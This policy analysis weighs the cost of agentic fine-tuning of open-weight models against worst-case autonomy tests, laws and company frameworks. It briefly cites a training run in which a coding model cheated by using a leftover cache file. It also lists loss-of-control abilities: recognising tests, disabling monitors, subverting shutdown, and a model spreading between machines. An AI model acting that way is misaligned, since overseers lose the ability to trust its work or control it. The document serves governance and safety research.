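A worst-case test that includes agentic fine-tuning assumes that someone other than the developer would pay for that training. One objection is that hardly anyone would. Removing refusals is cheap, but teaching a model to work reliably for hours takes thousands of practice tasks, long reinforcement learning runs and many processors. If only a handful of companies can afford that, requiring the test would hold developers responsible for something that almost no outsider could do.

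### Why agentic training costs more

Reinforcement learning needs jobs that a computer can score. For a coding agent, each job comes as an environment that contains an isolated copy of a software project, a request such as a bug report, and tests that check the agent's changes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 4,578 such jobs. Each update to the weights could require 512 environments at once, for eight attempts at each of 64 jobs, and providing them was a major engineering problem.

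Building the environments adds to the cost. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build 45,320 working environments from about 572,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. This cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. They spent another $576,000 running models in the environments and selecting useful results, which left about 13,000 recorded runs.

Flawed training environments can teach a model to cheat. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes a coding model trained partly on rebuilding deleted features. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to recover details of a deleted function. Cursor used monitoring tools to find such problems, and an outsider training an open model would need to do something similar.

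### What outsiders have paid

DeepSWE-Preview is a small, well-documented project by the research group Agentica and the cloud company Together AI. Together AI reports that the team trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 software tasks for six days, using 64 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor. Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview* reports a gain of about 20 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real software projects.

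Agentica's headline score of 59.0% depends on running several attempts and choosing between them. Joshua Berkowitz's *DeepSWE-Preview Sets a New Standard for Open-Source Coding Agents* reproduces a breakdown in which the model scores 42.2% on a single attempt. It therefore probably started from about 22%, so training raised its odds of success 2.6-fold. On METR's curve, its time horizon would have grown 2.6-fold if b is 1, or nearly fivefold if b is 0.6.

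Other academic runs have used similar or much less computing. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 168 to 401 processor-hours for each run on a 9-billion-parameter model. The table uses an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for every processor, although the projects used different types. It includes Beam, which Reflection AI trained itself, to show the cost of agentic training at a much larger scale.

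| Run | Starting model | Processors and time | Processor-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 168 to 401 | $500 to $1,200 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | 64 for 6 days | 9,216 | $28,000 |
| *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* | Qwen3-14B | 64 for 6 to 8 days | 9,216 to 12,288 | $28,000 to $37,000 |
| Beam | Reflection AI's own | About 10,500 for 4 weeks | About 7 million | $21 million |

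The reported hours are for finished runs, so the costs leave out salaries, failed experiments, the ordinary computers that host the environments, and the building of the environments themselves. Agentica took its 4,500 jobs from an existing collection. Building them at Fu and colleagues' average price would have cost about $90,000, or three times the computing bill.

### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor has done far more training on an outside model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how it made its coding model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters. Cursor first trained Kimi on a large body of code, then ran reinforcement learning in the same scaffold its customers use. It tested both Composer 2 and Kimi in that scaffold, and listed Moonshot's own scores for Kimi where it had them.

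| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | None | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

The gain is 25 points on Cursor's own benchmark, 11 points on Terminal-Bench if Moonshot's score is the starting point, and less than one point on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor drew CursorBench from its engineers' work and trained the model in the scaffold it used for testing, which may inflate the gain. But CursorBench tasks are also larger, with a median solution that changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Public benchmarks of small repairs could therefore miss much of what long agentic training adds, and they are weak evidence that a model can work alone for hours.

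Only Cursor's own statements indicate how much computing this took. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, as saying that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot used on the base. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same weights, Cursor puts its own share at 85%, which would be nearly six times as much as Moonshot's.

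Robinson was responding to criticism that Cursor had not disclosed the Kimi base, so he had a reason to emphasise Cursor's contribution. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports his figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different quantity. The evidence that the finished model is good is stronger. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents.

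Training raised the odds of success by similar factors for DeepSWE (2.6 on SWE-bench Verified) and Composer 2 (2.8 on CursorBench), but at vastly different costs. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it fits the earlier evidence that models with little agentic training have the most to gain, since Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, which was already a capable agent. This pattern supports the objection, because a model close to an autonomy threshold has probably already had much of the cheap training.

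However, more training still seems to bring gains. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the company's coding model kept improving with more training steps, though it also started to overthink and check its work excessively. Fu and colleagues found that scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data, with no sign of levelling off. This means that each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points, so each extra point takes more data than the last.

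### A comparison with the cost of the base model

DeepSWE used 64 processors for 144 hours, or 9,216 processor-hours. At $3 an hour, that is about $28,000. The cost of training Qwen3-32B itself has to be estimated. A common approximation for the arithmetic is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 32 billion parameters on an assumed 30 trillion tokens takes about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 4 million hours, which would cost $12 million at the same rental price. DeepSWE's run therefore cost about 0.2% as much as training the model it started from. If the true token count were half or double the assumed one, the share would be about 0.5% or 0.1%. The rental price doesn't affect the share as long as it is the same for both runs.

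The seven-figure computing budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests would pay for at least 36 runs of this size. So many university laboratories and small companies could afford the worst-case training for a mid-sized model with little agentic training. If Cursor's figures are right, its training used three to almost six times as much computing as the base model's. Few outsiders could spend that much, and one that could might train its own model instead. Cursor is now doing this with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing in total.

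Outsiders can also get some of the gain without training. *FC-SWE* (2026) reports a model that solved 27.9% of 500 software tasks with one attempt at each. Standard reinforcement learning raised this to 38.9%. Without this training, the model solved 42.9% when it could make up to three attempts at each task. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the trained model but needed no training run. However, the benchmark's tests showed after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and many real tasks have no such check.

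### The cost of running a large model

Anyone who trains or downloads a large model also has to pay to run it. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation, but the machine has to hold all of them in memory. At half a byte each, they take up about 520 gigabytes. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold them, and renting those would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,000 for a month of continuous use. Qwen3-32B would need only about 16 gigabytes in the same format, which fits on one high-end gaming card.

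A user who does not need the model all day can pay a company per token to run it. Cursor charges $0.50 per million tokens that Composer 2.5 reads and $2.50 per million that it writes. The trained model in *FC-SWE* used about two million tokens per job. Most of an agent's tokens come from rereading its own record, so a similar job would cost a little over a dollar at Cursor's prices. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5 costs less than a dollar per task on CursorBench.

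Companies also rent out training infrastructure. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that Thinking Machines published the weights of its model Inkling and offers fine-tuning on Tinker, its hosted service. Even Cursor relied on a partner, Fireworks AI, to run Kimi during reinforcement learning. Outsiders who use these services don't have to link large numbers of processors themselves, but they still need suitable training data. The host also regains the power to check identities and close accounts.

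### One group pays and others download

Cost matters less if one team can do the training and publish the result. Tse and colleagues make this argument about safeguards, using the four groups of users described earlier. Some teams have already published weights, training data and environments for agentic ability.

Agentica published DeepSWE's weights, and SpeedyLabsAI published those of *SA-SWE-32B*, an open reproduction of another software agent trained from Qwen3-32B. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Z.AI, for reasoning and agentic work on up to 512 H200 processors. Prime Intellect published the weights along with the training software, recipe and environments. Its model outscored Z.AI's own finished version by 8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, so outsiders can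 sometimes finish training a model better than its developer did.

Publishing training data may help others even more. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* contains 258,000 recorded runs by a larger open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, on 51,000 software jobs. Tests sorted the runs into successes and failures. After fine-tuning on this data, Qwen3-32B solved 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified on one attempt, 17 points more than DeepSWE, which was trained from the same starting model. Someone who downloads the data can train a model to imitate the successful runs and skip reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues have also published the environments that cost them $891,000.

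The reply is weaker for the largest models. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Kimi K2.5. Cursor, which says it did far more training than any of these groups, sells access to Composer and describes what it added as proprietary. A company that has spent millions on a better agent has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Most ordinary users could use a published agent of that size only through a hosting service.

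Agentic training attracts money that removing refusals does not, because businesses want models that finish long jobs, and publishing a good one brings customers to companies that sell computing. The biology start-up in METR's example, which fell outside the gpt-oss threat model, would be an unusual company, but it is ordinary for a company to retrain a model to be more autonomous and publish the weights. Prime Intellect did so openly and for legitimate purposes. A test that assumes a malicious outsider with limited means could therefore leave out the people most likely to make a model more autonomous.

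### Setting the adversary budget

A rule could set the adversary's budget as a share of the compute used to train the original model. A share well below 100% would exclude retraining from scratch. The budget would also be easy to calculate if developers had to report their total training compute.

An outsider's resources do not depend on what the developer spent, so using the same percentage for every model would be too lenient on small models and might be unrealistically strict on the largest. On the estimate above, 1% of Qwen3-32B's training computing is 40,000 processor-hours, or four times the DeepSWE run. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens, 1% is 1,250 hours, which would cost under $4,000. For a model at Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 operations, it is about 7 million hours, or $21 million.

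It would be better to use the share only as a limit:

B = min(A, s × C)

Here A is the amount of computing a capable outsider could plausibly pay for, C is the computing used to train the original model, and s is the fraction of C at which fine-tuning starts to look like building a new model. Suppose A is 333,000 processor-hours, or about $1 million, and s is a quarter. For Qwen3-32B, a quarter of C is 1 million hours, which is more than A, so the budget is A. For the 1-billion-parameter model, a quarter of C is only about 31,000 hours, so that is the budget.

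A regulator could base A on documented projects and revise it every year. Zhang similarly describes adversaries using observable and verifiable criteria where research is thin. Projects that publish their weights or data should count most, because others can use the results. Prime Intellect's 512 processors supplied more processor-hours in a day than DeepSWE used in its whole run, so a figure based only on academic projects would be too low.

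The budget should cover only computing and treat all published environments and recorded runs as free. Otherwise a tester could count $891,000 against the adversary's budget for environments that anyone can download. The tester also needs to report results at several points on the way to B. This adds little to the cost of training, because the tester can save copies of the model during a single run, much as *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* checked progress every ten steps. If the regulator later lowers A, the developer can read the new result off the same curve, but if A rises, the developer has to extend the run.

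Choosing a value for s also determines where the original developer's responsibility ends. Cursor's reported spending would exceed any share below 100%, so Moonshot would not have to anticipate Composer when it tested Kimi. A company that retrained a model on that scale would have to test the result as its own new model.

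## What do laws and company frameworks test today?

None of the laws and company frameworks described here sets an autonomy threshold in hours or gives a figure for the adversary's budget. Laws mostly start from the amount of computing used in training, which a regulator can check without running the model, while companies mostly start from dangerous capabilities. Both include autonomy, usually as one factor among several. According to Tse and colleagues, nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

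### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII.

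The Commission has to consider seven criteria: the model's size, training data, training compute, input and output types, evaluation results, reach among businesses and number of end users. The evaluation criterion covers the model's level of autonomy and scalability, its adaptability to new tasks and the tools it has access to. The annex gives no scale for any of these.

The reference to tools suits a hosted product better than a downloaded one. The Commission could count only the tools that the developer supplies, or any tools that users could connect. Only the broader reading would amount to a worst-case test. The Act's preamble favours that reading, because it lists autonomy, access to tools, release strategy and the potential to remove guardrails among the influences on systemic risk.

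The EU's training compute threshold is a poor guide to autonomy. By the earlier estimate, training Qwen3-32B used a little over half that amount. The extra training that produced DeepSWE would add very little to the total, although it probably more than doubled the model's time horizon. It also would not make Agentica responsible for a new model under the Commission's guidelines, which generally require a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

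Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of those models, open or closed, must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, although securing weights against theft achieves little after they are published.

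The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code lists what they should examine under three headings:

- Capabilities include autonomy, long-horizon planning, self-replication, automating AI research and evading human oversight.
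- Propensities include seeking power and harmfully resisting changes to the model's goals.
- Affordances and other sources of risk include access to tools, the release strategy, how easily people can remove guardrails, and the level of human oversight.

The code lists autonomy under capabilities and again under affordances, where the degree of model autonomy is an example of the level of human oversight. A signatory therefore has to consider both what the model can do alone and how much its users let it do alone. In the coding example, the company would have to report both the six-hour result and the ten-step limit.

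The code's rules on elicitation come close to a worst-case test. Signatories should adapt scaffolding and tools, and use methods such as fine-tuning, to avoid underestimating the model's capabilities. Their elicitation should match what realistic misusers could achieve and how people are expected to use the model. For an open-weight model, realistic misusers include people who can train it further, but the developer decides how large a budget to assume for them.

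Signatories also choose their own risk tiers, which they must define at least partly by capability. They must leave a safety margin to allow for abilities that testing missed, later improvements, and people getting round safeguards. The first two correspond roughly to e and g in the earlier formula. The code requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, taking the release strategy into account, and mentions fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks. A developer who publishes weights therefore cannot rely on refusals that resist only jailbreak prompts.

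### California and New York

California's SB 53 (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Some of the kinds of incident that count involve autonomy. One is a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Another is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Once the weights are released, the developer no longer controls downloaded copies, so this provision remains relevant to them because of the words "or user".

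The law counts weight release as deployment because published weights let third parties modify and copy the model. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", except when the access is mainly for development or evaluation.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they apply safeguards in response, and how they review both before deployment. Developers set the thresholds themselves. A framework may include a time horizon, but the law does not require one, or any fine-tuning before release.

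The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used similar language. It covered serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, and it defined deployment to include making a model available for modification and copying. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

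### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter federal bill on September 23, 2026, that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

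The sponsors' documents define superintelligence differently, in a way that matters for open weights. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Neither the press release nor Stan's account of the bill's text mentions modification.

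If the ban included the phrase about modification, it would resemble Aguirre's definition and, like that definition, set no figure for "easily". Otherwise, a developer could argue that only the model it published matters.

All the versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, whether or not it outperforms people at most tasks. This clause concerns what the system can do rather than what it usually does, so a tendency to refuse would be a weak argument that the system isn't covered. The clause does not list autonomy as a separate criterion, though it is hard to see how a system could disempower humanity without a great deal of it.

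The bill comes closer to an autonomy test where it covers AI that changes itself. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Stan adds that the official summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. These accounts give no number for either idea.

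A proposed US bill would almost certainly cover publishing weights. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligent systems, and that companies would need authorisation to distribute advanced models. Uploading weights to Hugging Face would naturally count as distributing them, and downloading them could count as acquiring them.

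The department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet, altered or made inoperative. Sanders and Casar also want it to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Neither power would reach copies of a released model that are already on other people's machines.

The bill is still in committee and has poor chances in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Another federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, deals with open weights more directly. Its definition of deployment includes releasing open-source systems, and its rules apply above 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A summary on Congress Docket describes deployment as releasing a system, or providing access to it,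 outside the developer's custody. Hosted access and a download would therefore trigger the same duties, which include handing over code, training data and weights on request. The bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system acts against human instructions or oversight. Because this definition describes behaviour, a test for it would partly measure propensity.

### Capability first, safeguards second

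Under the main company frameworks, a company first assesses how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, and then whether its safeguards reduce the danger enough for its planned release. Laws often combine these two questions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) provides for separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. For the capability report, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds available. For the safeguards report, they assess the protections on the planned product. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines its critical levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) had a similar sequence, in which capability thresholds determined which safeguards the company needed.

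Suppose two companies have identical weights. Each tests a copy with refusals removed, in a good scaffold, and concludes that the model could seriously help hackers. The first plans to sell access, so it can count its filters, account checks and monitoring as protections, and it can release the model if testers fail to get around them. The second plans to publish the weights, so it can count only protections that still work once outsiders have the weights. Since outsiders can remove refusals in minutes, it will probably have to withhold the model. If the capability test had shown little danger, both companies could have released it.

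In this structure, a company that publishes a model's weights faces the same capability threshold as one that doesn't, but it loses most of the deductions a developer may make after the capability test. Tse and colleagues would go further and lower the threshold for open-weight models.

All three companies' frameworks address autonomy mainly through the risk that models will automate or greatly accelerate AI development. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, for example, set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI also listed "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction, but only as a research category without a threshold of its own. A model could therefore do long office jobs unsupervised without crossing any of these thresholds.

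### Meta's different test for open weights

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* follows the same sequence but changes the capability test when the company plans to publish weights. Meta typically assesses a model before adding safeguards and gives it one of three ratings. "Moderate or lower" means the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. "High" means releasing the model could do so. "Critical" means that continued development alone could contribute to a scenario, or that release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. Meta may release a High or Critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

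The Critical rating does not fully separate capability from safeguards, because a company's ability to reduce a risk depends on how it releases the model. The same weights could therefore be rated High as a hosted product, where monitoring would contain the danger, and Critical as a download, where no safeguard would.

Testers also try harder to draw out a model's abilities when outsiders will be able to change it. In cybersecurity, Meta tests models for internal use without extra tools, and adds scaffolding and tools when testing models for its own apps or an API. It also adds fine-tuning if outsiders will be able to train the model, either from published weights or through a fine-tuning service.

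The extra training is meant to estimate an upper bound on the model's abilities in each dangerous subject, similar to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. For agents, testers also supply a scaffold suited to the task and a generous number of tokens, and they check the records for easily fixed failures. Under the framework, they may consider money and access to computing, but it gives no amounts. They consider the tools and scaffolds that exist at the time of the test, so the factor g, the allowance for progress after release, is missing.

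In the company's cybersecurity test, a model stays at moderate or lower if, in every category of simple hacking challenge, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is below 75%. Otherwise the company provisionally treats it as High until it has taken harder tests on realistic networks or large bodies of code. If the attempts were independent, a model would reach 75% with a success rate of only about 13% per attempt. If failures tended to repeat, with α at 0.5 in the earlier formula, it would need about 36%. This threshold is cautious for the first stage of a test, and more attempts would make it stricter.

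In Meta's example for biology, a protected model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a benchmark of dangerous requests, and at least 40% of the time against every attack in a typical set. These figures suit a hosted model better. For open weights, the framework says the company also considers adversaries who continue the model's training, which can usually bring the refusal rate close to zero. A High rating would therefore rule out publishing the weights unless the company had a safeguard that survived fine-tuning. Filtering the training data might help earlier in the process by reducing the dangerous capabilities that the capability test finds.

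The framework describes loss of control as the company no longer being able to evaluate a model's safety before release or to monitor the model while it operates. Abilities that could lead to this include doing a researcher's work on AI development autonomously and consistently, recognising tests, and disabling monitors. Unlike the cybersecurity scenarios, these have no published score. A downloaded agent needs no special ability to escape monitoring, because the user can leave the monitoring out. The company thinks that loss of control may be about as likely with any kind of release, including internal use, but that catastrophic misuse in biology or cybersecurity is more likely after an outside release.

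The company also plans to update its published risk report when it moves a model from closed access to open release. Under its framework, the company presumes that a model's original rating still holds after minor fine-tuning and new scaffolding. That is convenient for the company's own updates, but a worst-case test has to anticipate small changes by outsiders.

### The instruments compared

Tse and colleagues describe Chinese standards as having so far relied more on cooperation than on thresholds. They cite a recommendation from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, that developers of open models and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security duties. The table omits this guidance because it sets no test.

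| Instrument | What it measures | Autonomy criterion | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | One consideration within Annex XIII, with no scale | Partial exemption, which ends at systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Capabilities, propensities and affordances, in tiers that developers choose | Listed as a capability and as a matter of human oversight | Safeguards must withstand fine-tuning attacks, given the release strategy |
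| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, then developers' own capability thresholds | Serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Release counts as deployment |
| Sanders–Casar bill (proposed) | Performance compared with people, or capability to disempower humanity; 10^25 operations for advanced AI | None separately; self-improvement is a target | Ban on distribution; one summary covers easy modification |
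| S. 2938 (proposed) | Training compute above 10^26 operations, then federal evaluation | Acting against human instructions or oversight | Release counts as deployment |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks (2025 versions) | Capability without safeguards, then the safeguards | Automating or accelerating AI research | Same capability levels, with fewer safeguards left to count |
| Meta, version 2 | Risk before safeguards, then the remaining risk | Doing AI research autonomously, under loss of control | Extra fine-tuning in the capability test |

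## Could duties on hosts and users replace a test of the weights?

A developer loses most of its controls when it publishes a model's weights. Besides requiring a capability test, governments can still regulate the sites that distribute the files, the companies that run the model for customers, the people who modify it, the organisations that operate agents built on it, and the suppliers of computing power. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es, argues for this approach, with each rule applying to whoever controls the relevant decision. It supports blocking a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

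### Sites that distribute the weights

A law could order Hugging Face to remove a model, or to refuse any model above an autonomy threshold. The site now hosts thousands of altered models, so this would make them harder for ordinary users to find. But people who had already downloaded copies could keep using them and share them elsewhere.

The site would also need to know which uploads derive from a restricted model. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and more than 60% of its models have no documented parent, according to *modelDNA* (2026). Software can look for the parent in the weights, because fine-tuning leaves much of their structure intact. *modelDNA* describes one such tool, which reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, or roughly 1% to 2% of the file if each parameter takes two bytes.

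The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) distinguished fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from models that shared no ancestor with the original. It does not show which of two related models came first, though upload dates would usually settle that. It also treats distilled models as unrelated, so someone could avoid detection by training a new model to imitate the restricted one's answers. The method needs access to the weights, so it cannot detect copies that people keep to themselves.

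### Do restrictions travel with copies?

The developer can still try to use a model's licence to bind people who download it. The licence could, for example, forbid unattended runs of more than four hours. But people often modify models and publish the results, so the term would also have to bind users of the modified copies.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how long such restrictions stay visible. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between a model and one derived from it. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, such as surveillance, and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten generations. The share of descendants whose public licence information still showed a restriction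 halved about every 1.31 generations:

share = (1/2)^(g / 1.31)

where g is the number of generations. The curve gives about 20% after three generations and about 2% after seven.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether public records were enough to determine which terms applied. The records were enough for 38% of direct descendants and 9% of seventh-generation ones, though the share rose above half for some generations in between. The researchers call the seventh generation the "governance horizon" because it is the first where the share falls below 20%. They point out that legal duties do not lapse when the evidence disappears. A developer could still sue someone who broke the original terms, but that person might have had no way of knowing about them.

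Software packages keep their licence terms better than fine-tuned models do. On PyPI, the main repository for Python software, licences became less strict over the first two steps away from a restrictively licensed package and then roughly levelled off. Software lists the packages it depends on in a machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model carries its parent's abilities without any record of its parent's terms. The comparison is loose because Xu and colleagues measured how strict licences were on PyPI but how visible restrictions were on Hugging Face.

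Hugging Face could require better labelling. In simulations, Xu and colleagues first let unlabelled models inherit their ancestors' licence terms. This had no effect when enforcement was low, partly because many models had no ancestor with stated terms. They then required every model to have a declared licence, defaulting to a restrictive one if there was nothing to inherit. This moved the horizon to an average of 8.5 generations when the site enforced the rule for half of the unlabelled models, and to about 20 when it enforced the rule for three-quarters. The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 8 to more than 30.

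Restrictions also disappear when developers build a model into a product. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset, through a model, to an application on GitHub. Licences written for machine learning often prohibit certain uses, but only 4.2% of the links from models with these licences to applications preserved that type of licence. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has such a licence, and of the 321 applications that used the model and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's. Some of these losses may affect only the label, because a programmer can publish an application's code under a permissive licence and still tell users to obey the model's terms. The sample covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

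A licence limit on autonomy would therefore work best on companies that download the original model and have lawyers to read the terms. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), advises companies to check the licence before fine-tuning a model or redistributing the result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes measures for developers and repositories, but acknowledges that these measures also need technical means of detecting misuse and an enforced legal framework.

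### Companies that run the model for others

Many users pay a company to run the model instead of downloading the weights. That company has most of the controls that the developer gave up at release. Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes this partly to Anthropic running Claude on its own systems. A company that hosts an open-weight model can likewise see how its customers use it.

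Hosts also handle a lot of traffic. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, and Chinese models account for about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

To enforce an autonomy rule, a host could limit how many steps a customer's agent takes. An agent usually sends the record of its earlier steps with each request, so the host can count them. But the host can't tell whether a person or a program approved each step. A customer could also split a long job between hosts, or move to one in a country without the rule. Anthropic can cut a customer off from Claude, but a customer banned by one host of GLM-5.3 can buy access to the same model from another.

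Duties on hosts cover the largest models best, because few people can run those models at home. These duties would not cover private copies of smaller models, such as the Qwen model that spread between machines in Palisade's demonstration.

### People who modify the model

Under the European Commission's existing guidelines, anyone whose changes to a model exceed the one-third threshold generally becomes the provider of a new model, as Cursor probably would with Composer 2.

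By the earlier estimate, a third of the computing used to train Qwen3-32B is about 1.3 million processor-hours, or $4 million at $3 an hour. DeepSWE's training would have had to run about 145 times as long to fall under the rule. The rule therefore does not cover most cheap ways of making a model more autonomous, including new scaffolds.

A 33% threshold for modifiers would also leave a gap if combined with a worst-case test. The example budget of 333,000 processor-hours is about 8% of the computing used to train Qwen3-32B. The developer would have to anticipate modifications up to that size, and a modifier would be responsible for those above 33%, so nobody would have to test one that used 20%. A regulator could close the gap by lowering the modifier's threshold to the budget in the developer's test, so that anyone who exceeded it would have to run a new test.

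Such a rule would be enforceable against Cursor or Prime Intellect, which put their names on what they make. Anonymous uploaders could ignore it, and lineage software would identify the model they started from but not who they were.

### Organisations that operate agents

Rules on how models are deployed work best for organisations that run agents. Z.AI cannot control Revolut's copy of GLM-5.3, but a government with authority over Revolut could require the company to keep logs, limit how long agents run, or have a person approve certain actions. Inspectors could enforce these rules even though the weights are public, because they would check how Revolut has set up the system.

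This kind of rule works well for preventing accidents. An employee who turns off approval prompts out of impatience has little reason to hide it, and an employer can prevent it by locking the setting. The rule works less well against people who intend harm, and inspectors may arrive only after an agent has done damage.

Operators may also be the only people able to report an incident involving an open-weight model. The UK government is considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, in connection with its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. She said a reporting duty might apply only to the victims of incidents, such as providers of essential services. If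 an agent run privately by someone else attacked a hospital, the hospital could report the attack but might not know which model the agent used.

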